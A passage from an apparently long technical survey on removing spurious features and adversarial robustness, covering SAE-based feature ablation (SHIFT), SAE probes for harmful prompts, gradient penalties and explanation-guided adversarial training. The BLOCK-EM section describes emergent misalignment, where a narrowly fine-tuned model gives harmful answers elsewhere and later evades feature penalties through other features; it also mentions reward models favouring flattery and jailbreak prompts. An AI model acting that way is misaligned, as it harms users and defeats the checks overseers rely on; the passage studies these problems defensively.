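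1. Train a classifier on a language model's activations, and find the SAE features with the largest effects on its accuracy.
2. Have a person inspect each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features removed.

The researchers tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a set of professional biographies. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. With Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the procedure found 67 influential features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. With the larger Gemma-2-2B, they judged 43 of 46 irrelevant.

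The table shows percentage accuracy on the balanced test data, overall and for the worst of the four groups.

| Method | Pythia, all | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, all | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
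| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 92.9 |
| Features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 56.7 |
| Neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 5.6 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 93.1 |

SHIFT with retraining matched the overall accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any biographies of male nurses or female professors. Retraining didn't bring the bias back, because the new classifier could no longer use the removed features to predict gender. On Gemma, the concept bottleneck, which classifies a text only by its similarity to a list of named concepts, outperformed SHIFT without retraining but not SHIFT with retraining.

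Automatically chosen features did about as well as the ones people chose, but the automatic selection needed balanced data with gender labels, which a developer in this situation wouldn't have. Choosing neurons in the same way was much less effective, and on Gemma it lowered performance on the worst-performing group. The neurons that carried information about gender also helped to identify the profession, as in the toy example.

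Removing random features had almost no effect, but this control may have been too weak. An SAE has thousands of features, most of them inactive on any one text, so a random selection from the whole set would remove very little. A stronger control would be to remove a random selection of the influential features. For Gemma, only three of the 46 influential features were kept after human judgement, and removing all 46 before retraining would show whether that judgement contributed anything.

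### A task that needed only a word list

The post *SHIFT relies on token level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that this task is too simple to show that SAEs are useful. It reports that removing only ten of the 55 Pythia features gave 85.6% accuracy, close to the 88.5% from removing all 55. These ten are directly after the embedding layer, where the model has not yet combined information from different words. Removing only the other 45 gave a similar 84%, but accuracy on the worst group was 58.5%, compared with 72.3% when removing the ten.

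Without using an SAE, they then deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a classifier on Pythia's first layer. The classifier reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. The same deletion gave only 86.5% when they used the fourth layer, as in the original experiment, so using the first layer helped.

Internal features should have an advantage over word lists when the unwanted cue isn't tied to particular words. The post suggests reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, as a better test. A reward model may give higher scores to answers that flatter the user than to correct ones, and no word list separates the two kinds of answer.

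Researchers have since turned SHIFT into a benchmark for comparing SAEs. *AbsTopK* (2025) gives the score as

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}},$$

where the three accuracies are those after removing features, before removing them, and for a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. Applied to the table above, before retraining, the formula gives 0.86 for Pythia and 0.30 for Gemma. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses the benchmark to compare two ways of training SAEs. Its new method did better at every level of sparsity on Pythia-160M, but on Gemma 2 2B the standard method had a slight advantage when few features were active. Such comparisons help to choose between SAEs, but a comparison with simple deletion would still be necessary to show that an SAE is worth using.

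Automated methods can also replace the human judge. *UNMASK* (2026) finds suspicious patterns in text, tests whether the classifier relies on them, and uses the confirmed ones to form groups of examples for retraining the last layer. On BERT, an older language model, the test confirmed nine of ten candidate patterns. Accuracy on HANS, a test set designed to defeat shortcuts based on overlapping words, rose by up to 12.6 percentage points. On a dataset of online comments, the automatic groups gave the same worst-group accuracy (70.1%) as hand-labelled ones.

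### Blocking features during fine-tuning

SHIFT edits a classifier after training. Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) instead removes chosen directions during a language model's fine-tuning, so the model learns the task without them and generalises differently. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) uses a penalty for a similar purpose. The goal was to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as giving bad financial advice, also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

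They choose the features by experiment, without a person judging relevance:

1. Fine-tune one copy of the model without protection, and find the SAE features whose average activation changes most.
2. Add each candidate's direction to the original model's activations and check whether harmful answers increase. Then push the misaligned copy the opposite way and check whether they decrease.
3. Rank the features that pass both tests by the largest effect they achieve without making too many answers incoherent, and keep the best.

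The original model is then fine-tuned again with a penalty on the selected features. If $z_k$ is the current activation of feature $k$ and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ its activation in the original model, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \in K^+}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_k^{\text{base}} - z_k\big)^2\Big],$$

where $K^+$ contains the features that rose with misalignment and $K^-$ those that fell. A feature in $K^+$ that goes from 1 to 1.5 costs 0.25, while a drop to 0.5 costs nothing. The training loss adds this penalty with a weight $\lambda$.

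The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 5,900 examples of bad financial advice and 20 selected features. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers on separate test prompts from 0% to 40%. A $\lambda$ of 1,000 reduced it to 21% with almost no loss of coherence, and 100,000 reduced it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. Freezing the layers after the penalised one worked better, cutting harmful answers from 38% to 3% while incoherence stayed near its original level. The model still learned the intended narrow task of giving bad financial advice.

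The features found with financial advice also worked for other subjects. One setting of the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six subjects, including law and health. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that their method balanced safety and the intended task better than four alternatives, including a general penalty on departing from the original model's outputs. That comparison matters because a general penalty is the closest equivalent to regularisation without a mask.

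They also penalised random features, as a control, and the features whose activation had changed most. These penalties produced no reduction or only a partial one. Automatic selection can therefore work well, but here it had to test what each feature does.

With longer training, however, the harmful answers returned, even under strong penalties. Freezing the later layers didn't prevent this. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the trained model's activations at the penalised layer with the original model's during generation, the harmful behaviour disappeared, so the signal for it was already present at that layer. The model had apparently learned to produce the behaviour through different features. A new search found other features at that layer that could also produce it, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower.

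The results also held on models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Developers have trained SAEs for much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, but success at 8 billion parameters doesn't show that 20 features would be enough for those models.

### Random SAEs and probes without SAEs

Comparing the selected features with randomly chosen ones tests the selection but not the SAE itself. To test the SAE, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomised parts of it in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). One baseline fixed the feature directions at random values, another fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active, and a third let the directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

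On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, these baselines nearly matched fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 for interpretability, while trained SAEs scored 0.90. The respective scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for identifying a concept from a few features, and 0.73 and 0.72 for editing facts by changing features. The third baseline isn't entirely random, since its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees, so some real learning was possible. Still, the results are a reason to run SHIFT with such a baseline SAE. If it removed gender just as well, the learned directions would not explain SHIFT's success.

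Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, mostly the common ones, while reconstructing 71% of the variance. SHIFT's human judge may therefore never see a feature for a rare spurious cue.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results on a more practical task. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's activations, to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. To test the probes on data unlike their training data, they used prompts from different sources and new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests. They also included harmful texts with harmless instructions, such as a request to repeat the text in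 capital letters.

The researchers expected probes that use only a few SAE features to rely less on spurious cues than a dense probe, which uses all the activations. Instead, the dense probe did better on shifted data, with an AUROC above 99.9%. Probes with about 20 SAE features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on shifted ones, and probes with a single feature could not fit the training data. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

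Part of the problem was that the SAE lost information. Training a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations lowered AUROC by only 0.2 percentage points on familiar test data, but by 4.8 points on shifted data.

The SAE features did help the team find spurious cues in the dataset. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected such differences before training the final probes, so the dense probe benefited from the SAE too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods find spurious correlations about as well.

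These results do not directly contradict SHIFT. SHIFT uses SAE features to remove a cue and leaves the rest of the activations in place, whereas a probe built from a few features discards everything else, including information it may need. Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority but still consider SAEs useful for investigating unexpected model behaviour. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also says that future SAEs may be useful even if current ones are not.

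### Detecting a concept and controlling the output

A feature can reliably indicate a concept without reliably affecting the output. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, measured both properties in GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the museum, Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on these prompts produced features that were much more active when a particular name was the right answer.

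Munigety tested the ten most selective features as detectors and removed them one at a time. The effect of removal is how much the right name's lead over the wrong one fell on average, in logits (the model's raw scores for possible next tokens).

| Test prompts | Detection AUC | Effect of removal (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| New places and objects | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Sentence reworded | 1.00 | 0.42 |

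The reworded sentences began "After Mary and Tom arrived at" and continued "it was Tom who handed". The features remained strongly active on them, but removing one had less than half the original effect. For the name Sid, the effect fell from 0.85 to 0.08. The model's overall preference for the right name fell by only 14%, which can't explain the change.

The perfect detection score doesn't show that the feature tracked the answer, because the negative examples didn't contain the name at all. A feature that only responded to the name would also have scored 1.00. Including prompts in which the name was the wrong answer would have been a better test. The experiment also used a small SAE trained only on this task, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other models.

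Even with the original wording, the model was still correct on 98% of prompts after 15 of these features were removed together. Other parts of the network evidently carried the same information, much as other features took over in the longer BLOCK-EM training. Developers trying to remove a spurious cue should therefore measure how removing a feature affects the model on reworded and shifted inputs, because the model may no longer rely on that feature there, even if it still responds to the cue.

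## Smoother gradients and resistance to adversarial attack

A person or a test must identify an unwanted feature before anyone can remove it. Gradient regularisation skips this step by making the model less sensitive to every part of the input. Researchers use it mainly against adversarial examples. The method is closely related to attribution because most attackers compute the same kind of gradient that a saliency map displays.

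### From the gradient to the size of an attack

Let $L(x)$ be the classification loss at input $x$, and suppose an attacker may change each feature by at most $\epsilon$. For small changes $\delta$, the loss is approximately linear:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i \delta_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}.$$

The attacker does the most damage by moving every feature by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, so $\delta_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\partial L/\partial x_i)$. This is the single-step attack FGSM. Each feature contributes $\epsilon\,|\partial L/\partial x_i|$, so the loss rises by $\epsilon\lVert\nabla L\rVert_1$, where the L1 norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ sums absolute values. If the limit instead applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, the loss rises by $\epsilon\lVert\nabla L\rVert_2$. Shrinking the gradient should therefore make small attacks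 less effective.

The toy classifier $s = 3x_1 + 4x_2$, where $x_1$ is shape and $x_2$ is background, gives the cow on grass at $(2, 1)$ a score of 10. Moving both features by $\epsilon$ towards "camel" lowers the score by $7\epsilon$, so the answer flips when each feature changes by about 1.43. The repaired classifier $s = 3x_1$ gives the same picture a score of 6, and the same move lowers its score by $3\epsilon$, so the answer flips at a change of 2. But the Euclidean distance to the boundary is 2 for both classifiers (10/5 and 6/3), so the repair corrects the answer for cows on sand without making a Euclidean attack on this picture harder.

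A classifier can also become harder to attack while still relying on the background. Two classifiers in the table keep the cow's score at 10 with the smallest possible gradient, one in Euclidean length and the other in L1 norm.

| Classifier | Change per feature to flip $(2,1)$ | Euclidean change to flip $(2,1)$ | Score of the cow in open desert, $(2,-5)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3x_1+4x_2$, original | 1.43 | 2.00 | −14 |
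| $3x_1$, repaired | 2.00 | 2.00 | 6 |
| $4x_1+2x_2$, smallest Euclidean length | 1.67 | 2.24 | −2 |
| $5x_1$, smallest L1 norm | 2.00 | 2.00 | 10 |

The classifier that best resists Euclidean attacks still labels the cow in open desert a camel. The L1 penalty removes the background, but only because shape has the larger value in this picture. For a cow at $(1, 2)$, the same penalty would produce $5x_2$ and remove the shape, because a uniform gradient penalty does not take into account which feature is stable.

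### Penalising every gradient

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested such a penalty as a defence. Training minimises

$$L(x) + \lambda\,\lVert\nabla_x L(x)\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Drucker and Le Cun had introduced the idea in 1992 under the name "double backpropagation". It is nearly the same as RRR, the penalty on marked regions, with the whole input marked as irrelevant.

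They compared it with adversarial training and defensive distillation on small convolutional networks for digits and letters. Defensive distillation trains a network on the softened predictions of an earlier copy. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the network, while a transferred attack reuses images altered to fool another network.

Gradient regularisation worked best against transferred attacks. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better against changes no larger than those it had trained on, but gradient regularisation generally did better against larger ones. The comparison favours gradient regularisation somewhat, since Ross and Doshi-Velez chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on transferred attacks. Against white-box attacks, gradient regularisation did better than no defence but worse than adversarial training. On house numbers, combining the two defences worked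 better against white-box attacks than either did alone.

Attacks on the gradient-regularised networks also changed the images in more meaningful ways. In a pilot study, 11 people labelled altered images that the network had given the attacker's chosen label. For handwritten digits, people chose the same label as the network for 16.4% of the images made to attack gradient-regularised networks, compared with 2.0% for undefended networks. For house numbers, the figures were closer, at 46.3% and 40.0%. By Freiesleben's definition, an altered image is a counterfactual rather than an adversarial example when people agree with its new label. The study was small and didn't include adversarially trained networks.

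The derivation above suggests using the L1 norm when the attacker's limit applies to each pixel. Ross tried this on CIFAR-10, and the L1 penalty tended to protect against FGSM better than the squared Euclidean penalty. The resulting gradients were not noticeably sparser, though, so the gain did not come from relying on fewer pixels.

### Gradient masking

A small gradient doesn't guarantee that a model is hard to attack. The original toy classifier gives the cow at $(2, 1)$ a probability of 0.99995, and its loss gradient has an L1 norm of only 0.0003. A change of 1.5 per feature should raise the loss by about 0.0005 according to the linear approximation, but it actually lowers the score to −0.5 and raises the loss from almost zero to 0.97. The approximation fails because the loss curves sharply upward as the input approaches the boundary.

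Multiplying both weights by 100 would leave the boundary where it is, so a change of 1.43 per feature would still flip the answer. But the probability would be so close to 1 that a computer would round the loss gradient to zero. FGSM would then have no direction to follow and would return the original picture, so someone who tested only with FGSM would wrongly conclude that the classifier was perfectly robust.

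Ross and Doshi-Velez observed this effect, known as gradient masking, in the networks trained with defensive distillation. On two of the three datasets, the gradients vanished and FGSM usually left the images unchanged. Images that fooled other networks still fooled the distilled ones. A version of FGSM that pushes images toward a chosen wrong class also worked, because the gradient of its loss did not vanish.

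Gradients can also mislead an attacker without vanishing. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained an image network on FGSM examples. At one point in training, the network correctly classified 52% of images attacked with FGSM but fewer than 10% of those attacked with 100 steps of PGD. PGD can follow a curved loss because it recomputes the gradient after each small step, while keeping the total change within a set limit.

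Researchers now commonly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks. It includes several kinds of gradient-based attack and one, called Square, that needs only the model's outputs. A high score doesn't prove that a model is robust, only that these attacks failed.

Some simple checks can reveal gradient masking. Accuracy should fall to zero as the permitted change grows, and running an attack for longer should eventually make little difference. Transferred attacks should be weaker than direct ones, because a direct attacker has more information. If they are stronger, the model's own gradients are probably misleading. A gradient-regularised network from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues passed all of these checks. Its accuracy was 63.6% under a transferred attack, 54% under the same attack applied directly, and 51.6% under AutoAttack. Doubling the steps for most of AutoAttack's components raised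 the success rate by only 0.02 percentage points.

### Gradient penalties and adversarial training on ImageNet

Adversarial training, the standard defence, doesn't rely on a linear approximation. It solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_n+\delta), y_n\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. For each batch of images, training first searches for the most harmful permitted change, usually with PGD, and then updates the network to classify the altered images correctly. The search is expensive because every PGD step requires another pass forwards and backwards through the network.

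Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested whether a gradient penalty could replace this search. They trained on unaltered images with the loss

$$0.8\,L(x) + 1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\lVert\nabla_x L(x)\rVert_1,$$

where $\epsilon = 4/255$ is the size of attack to withstand and $\sigma$ accounts for the scaling of pixel values. Apart from the weights, this is the linear estimate of the loss under attack. The network was a Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, already trained on ImageNet. The table shows percentage accuracy on normal images and under AutoAttack with three limits on the change to each pixel, along with the training time per batch.

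| Training | Normal images | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8 | 72.0 | 66.2 | 51.6 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2 | 72.5 | 67.4 | 56.1 | 2.94 |

The penalty achieved 92% of adversarial training's adversarial accuracy at the largest limit, using 63% of the computing time. Raising its weight from 1.2 to 1.4 increased adversarial accuracy to 52.5% but reduced accuracy on normal images by about 1.5 points. In these 2024 results, both defences lost more than six points of accuracy on normal images.

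Earlier gradient penalties did much worse on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute this mainly to the activation function, the simple nonlinear operation that each unit applies. They trained versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in this function and tested them against attacks that could change the input by up to 4/255.

| Training | Activation | Normal images (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
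|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| Gradient penalty | GeLU (smooth) | 60.3 | 30.0 |
| Adversarial training | ReLU | 59.5 | 31.6 |
| Adversarial training | GeLU (smooth) | 59.3 | 32.6 |

ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, so the network's gradient can jump when a small change in the input or the weights takes a unit past that corner. Reducing a gradient penalty requires calculating how the gradient changes with the weights, and the jumps make this calculation unreliable. Adversarial training uses only the ordinary gradient and was barely affected. Gradient penalties therefore require smooth networks in practice. Smoothness also helped Meyer and colleagues keep attributions stable when they retrained a model. The optimiser mattered too, since training collapsed without an adaptive one, even in smooth networks.

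The remaining gap between the penalty and adversarial training seems to come from how the networks behave away from the training images. On normal images, the gradients of the two robust transformers had the same average Euclidean length, 0.31, compared with 28.7 after ordinary training. Along the path of an attack, however, the gradient grew faster in the network trained with the penalty. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the adversarially trained network with the gradient penalty on attacked images, its adversarial accuracy rose from 56.1% to 56.5%.

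None of these accuracies indicates how the networks would handle a cow on sand.

### Why robust networks have clearer gradients

Tsipras and colleagues noticed that adversarially trained networks have gradients that make sense to people. An ordinary network's gradient usually looks like noise, while a robust network's tends to follow the outline of the object. Repeatedly changing an image to raise a robust network's score for "horse" makes horse-like shapes appear. Such gradients are usually called "perceptually aligned". Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found them in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of the input. Adversarial training is therefore not the only cause.

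For a linear classifier without a constant term, the distance from $x$ to the boundary is the length of $x$ times the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between $x$ and $w$. The more closely the gradient $w$ resembles the input, the further the input lies from the boundary, so robustness and this resemblance are necessarily related. Etmann and colleagues also examined the connection between robustness and saliency maps in 2019.

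Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation for deep networks. They assume that real images occupy a thin, curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible images. Near an image, a small change can either run along this surface, giving another realistic image, or lead away from it. If $P$ projects a vector onto the surface's directions at $x$, the share of the gradient that leads away from the surface is

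$$\rho = \frac{\lVert\nabla f(x) - P\,\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}.$$

They prove that, for very small random noise, $\rho$ is also the share of the model's response that comes from the unrealistic part of the noise. A model that responds little to unrealistic changes therefore has a gradient made up of realistic ones, which is why people can recognise something in it. Their experiments support this for networks trained with gradient penalties, noise or adversarial examples.

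But a realistic gradient can still rely on unstable features. Suppose the toy training pictures all lie on the line through $(2, 1)$, with cows on grass at one end and camels on sand at the other. Along this line, more grass always comes with a more cow-like shape, so a "realistic" change involves both. $\rho$ is 0.2 for both the original weights $(3, 4)$ and the repaired weights $(3, 0)$. It is zero, the best possible value, for $(4, 2)$, although this classifier relies on the background and fails in open desert.

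This is consistent with the theory of Srinivas and colleagues, who prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier stay within the "signal", the part of the input that carries information about the label. The rest is the "distractor", which must be statistically independent of the label, like the varied backgrounds in their example of cat and dog photographs. In a dataset where cows always stand on grass, the grass is not independent of the label and counts as signal, so a network could have clear gradients that highlight it.

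### Training for clear gradients

Robust training produces clear gradients, but this doesn't establish that clear gradients produce robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse direction by training networks to have such gradients without showing them any attacked images. Their loss is

$$L(x) + \lambda\sum_{c}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_c(x),\, g_c(x)\big)\Big],$$

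where $f_c$ is the score of class $c$ and $g_c(x)$ is a target direction that should make the image look more like class $c$. The loss constrains only the gradient's direction and places no explicit limit on its size.

Their simplest targets point from the image towards an example of class $c$. This can be one arbitrary training image used for the whole class, the average image of the class, or the nearest image from a limited set. A more principled target uses a diffusion model, a generative model that turns noise into images step by step. By Bayes' rule,

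$$\nabla_x \log p(c\mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x\mid c) - \nabla_x \log p(x).$$

A diffusion model can estimate both terms on the right for slightly noisy images, and their difference serves as the target. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Both attacks are versions of AutoAttack. One limits the total change to the image to a Euclidean distance of 0.5, and the other limits the change to each pixel to 8/255.

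| Training | Normal images | Euclidean attack | Per-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Towards one arbitrary image per class | 79.5 | 46.6 | 13.5 |
| Towards the class average | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 |
| Towards the nearest image | 80.7 | 42.1 | 7.5 |
| Target from a diffusion model | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| Adversarial training, Euclidean | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
| Adversarial training, per pixel | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |

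Aligning the gradients clearly increased robustness, and better targets increased it further. But a single arbitrary image per class was enough for most of the gain against Euclidean attacks, which suggests that much of the benefit doesn't depend on an especially meaningful gradient. Isolating the effect of meaning would also require training towards equally smooth targets unrelated to the class, like the random masks used to test explanation-guided training.

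On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, diffusion targets gave 43.5% accuracy under a per-pixel attack, compared with 28.3% for adversarial training. For a vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the targets raised accuracy on normal images from 80.5% to 85.8%. Ganz and colleagues suggest that the targets help regularise a network that is large for its dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy under the per-pixel attack was only 5.5%.

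Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran a related experiment on full ImageNet with a much simpler target. They trained the Swin Transformer so that its class gradients resembled a map of the image's edges. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 rose from zero to 35.0%, about 60% of what adversarial training achieved. They consider this significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness.

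Their other measurements complicate this interpretation. Edge strength correlated at 0.61 with the edge-trained network's saliency maps, and at 0.56 with those of both the adversarially trained network and the one trained with a gradient penalty. The edge-trained network thus had the most edge-like saliency maps, yet it was the least robust of the three. In another version, they compared edges with the saliency map itself, which ignores the gradient's sign. Training made the two match, but the network didn't become robust, because the gradient's sign switched rapidly from pixel to pixel.

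These experiments show that training a gradient's direction can make a network robust, though perhaps indirectly. A gradient that has to follow large shapes in every image may also change more slowly between similar images, which would itself make attacks harder. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare networks whose gradients are equally large and smooth and differ only in how meaningful they look.

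### Keeping attributions stable under attack

Robust attribution training penalises changes in a model's attributions under attack. IG-NORM, a method published in 2019, does this with integrated gradients. They suit this purpose because they always add up to a change in output. If one computes them for the loss, with the original input $x$ as the baseline and the attacked input $x'$ as the endpoint, then

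$$L(x') - L(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i \le \sum_i |\mathrm{IG}_i| .$$

Keeping the total attribution small therefore limits how much the attack can raise the loss. In practice, training can do this only for the attacks it finds.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, point out that a network's attribution map can remain stable while highlighting a misleading region. Their method, EGAT, adds a guide mask to adversarial training. It combines four losses, where $\Phi(x)$ is the Grad-CAM map for image $x$:

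1. The usual classification loss.
2. An adversarial loss, which compares the image with a version attacked by PGD. It penalises differences between the two predictions and between the two Grad-CAM maps.
3. A guidance loss, which penalises differences between $\Phi(x)$ and the guide mask $M(x)$.
4. A regularisation loss, which requires a correct answer on blends of two images from the same class and adds DRE's consistency and sparsity penalties on the Grad-CAM maps.

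The guide mask is a greyscale copy of the image. Chen and colleagues argue that greyscale captures contrast and often highlights the boundaries of objects. The mask requires no human annotation, but it measures brightness rather than relevance. For a black cow in snow, the mask would be lightest over the snow and darkest over the cow, so the guidance loss would reward the network for using the background.

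### How much of EGAT's gain comes from the guide mask?

Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on each of the four VLCS photograph collections and each of the four Terra Incognita camera locations. They tested each network on new images from the same source, with and without a 10-step PGD attack. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over the eight sources.

| Training | Normal images | PGD attack |
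|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8 | 13.1 |
| Gradient regularisation | 78.4 | 20.1 |
| IG-NORM | 85.3 | 19.7 |
| DRE | 85.3 | 23.8 |
| EGAT | 85.7 | 56.5 |

The paper's abstract reports a 37% gain in adversarial accuracy without naming the baseline. The closest match in the table is the 36.8-point gap between EGAT and IG-NORM.

The comparison lacks the most important baseline, plain adversarial training with PGD. A method that trains on PGD examples should do well against a PGD attack, with or without explanations. Gradient regularisation was also at a disadvantage because a standard ResNet-50 uses ReLU. This may have contributed to gradient regularisation's low accuracy on normal images at one camera location, which was 45.6%, compared with 79.1% for ordinary training. The tests also included FGSM with and without momentum and a diffusion-based attack, but not AutoAttack.

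An ablation suggests that the guide mask isn't responsible for the gain. Without the guidance loss, average adversarial accuracy was 58.1%, slightly higher than the full method's 56.5%. Removing the adversarial loss instead reduced average adversarial accuracy from 50.5% to 17.4% on the seven sources other than Caltech101. Chen and colleagues say that the version without guidance may be a reasonable choice when nobody needs the explanations.

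Despite its name, the "AT-only" version still includes every other attribution term. The adversarial loss compares Grad-CAM maps before and after the attack, and the regularisation loss constrains the maps of blended images. The ablation is therefore evidence against the greyscale mask, but it can't show whether keeping attributions stable helps. Testing that would also require removing the Grad-CAM terms from the other two losses.

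Chen and colleagues argue that the guidance loss improves explanations, but their results are mixed. Comprehensiveness measures how much the correct class's probability drops when the highlighted region is removed, so higher is better. Guidance raised the average from 37.4 to 42.0 but helped on only four of the eight sources. Sufficiency measures the drop when only the highlighted region remains, so lower is better. Guidance made sufficiency worse on six sources and raised the average from 28.2 to 34.3.

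### EGAT under distribution shift

EGAT also comes with a theoretical argument about changes of background. If an image's background changes by an amount $\Delta$ while the object stays the same, the output changes by at most

$$\lVert\nabla_{\text{bg}} f\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert + \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term contains the model's sensitivity to the background, and $\kappa$ limits how quickly its gradient can change. Chen and colleagues argue that penalising unstable attributions reduces both terms and so makes EGAT provably more stable than ordinary adversarial training.

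The bound is valid under its assumptions, but it doesn't support that conclusion. The toy classifier's gradient is constant, so $\kappa$ is zero. Its sensitivity to the background is still 4, however, and changing the background from 1 to −2 lowers the score by 12. Stable attributions can reduce the second term without affecting the first. The proof also treats the attribution as the input gradient, whereas EGAT uses Grad-CAM.

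In their shift experiments, Chen and colleagues trained a network on one VLCS collection and tested it on each of the others. Over the twelve pairs, accuracy averaged 61.5% with ordinary training, 62.6% with IG-NORM, 63.6% with gradient regularisation and 65.9% with EGAT. EGAT beat gradient regularisation on eight pairs, tied on one and lost on three. The advantage is modest, and because they did not repeat the ablation under shift, it could come from any of the added losses.

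The comparison with DRE is unreliable. For three pairs of collections, DRE's reported accuracy is identical when the training and test collections are swapped, which is very unlikely by chance. For example, training on Caltech101 and testing on SUN09 gives 34.75%, and so does the reverse. The results for SGDrop, a method that hides the most salient features during training, have the same problem. This re-run therefore can't settle the earlier doubts about whether DRE improves accuracy on new sources.

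Varying the quality of the guide mask gave more informative results. The table's caption names VOC2007 as the training collection, but the figures match those of networks trained on Caltech101. The accuracies below are averages over the other three collections.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.9 |
| Gradient regularisation | 43.0 |
| EGAT, greyscale mask with heavy noise | 38.4 |
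| EGAT, greyscale mask with light noise | 41.1 |
| EGAT, greyscale mask | 41.3 |
| EGAT, human-labelled mask | 47.5 |

Accuracy rose with the quality of the mask, and human-labelled masks added 6.2 points over greyscale ones, so the content of the guidance did matter here. But with greyscale masks, EGAT was less accurate than plain gradient regularisation, which uses no guidance. The experiment covers only one training collection. Heavy noise may also mislead the network, so EGAT with no mask would be a better baseline than EGAT with a noisy one.

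## Counterfactuals as training examples

A pair of training examples can be more specific than a gradient penalty, which treats every feature alike, or a mask, which marks a region without specifying which property of it matters. If someone edits a photograph of a cow on grass to replace the cow with a camel, the correct label changes but the grass stays the same, so a classifier can't label both pictures correctly from the grass alone. Researchers call a training set with such pairs counterfactually augmented data.

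In this section, a "counterfactual" is an input that an editor has changed so that its correct label is different, which doesn't require a model. In the earlier sections, it was an input changed so that the model's output is different. The distinction matters when a model generates its own training examples.

### How an edited pair works

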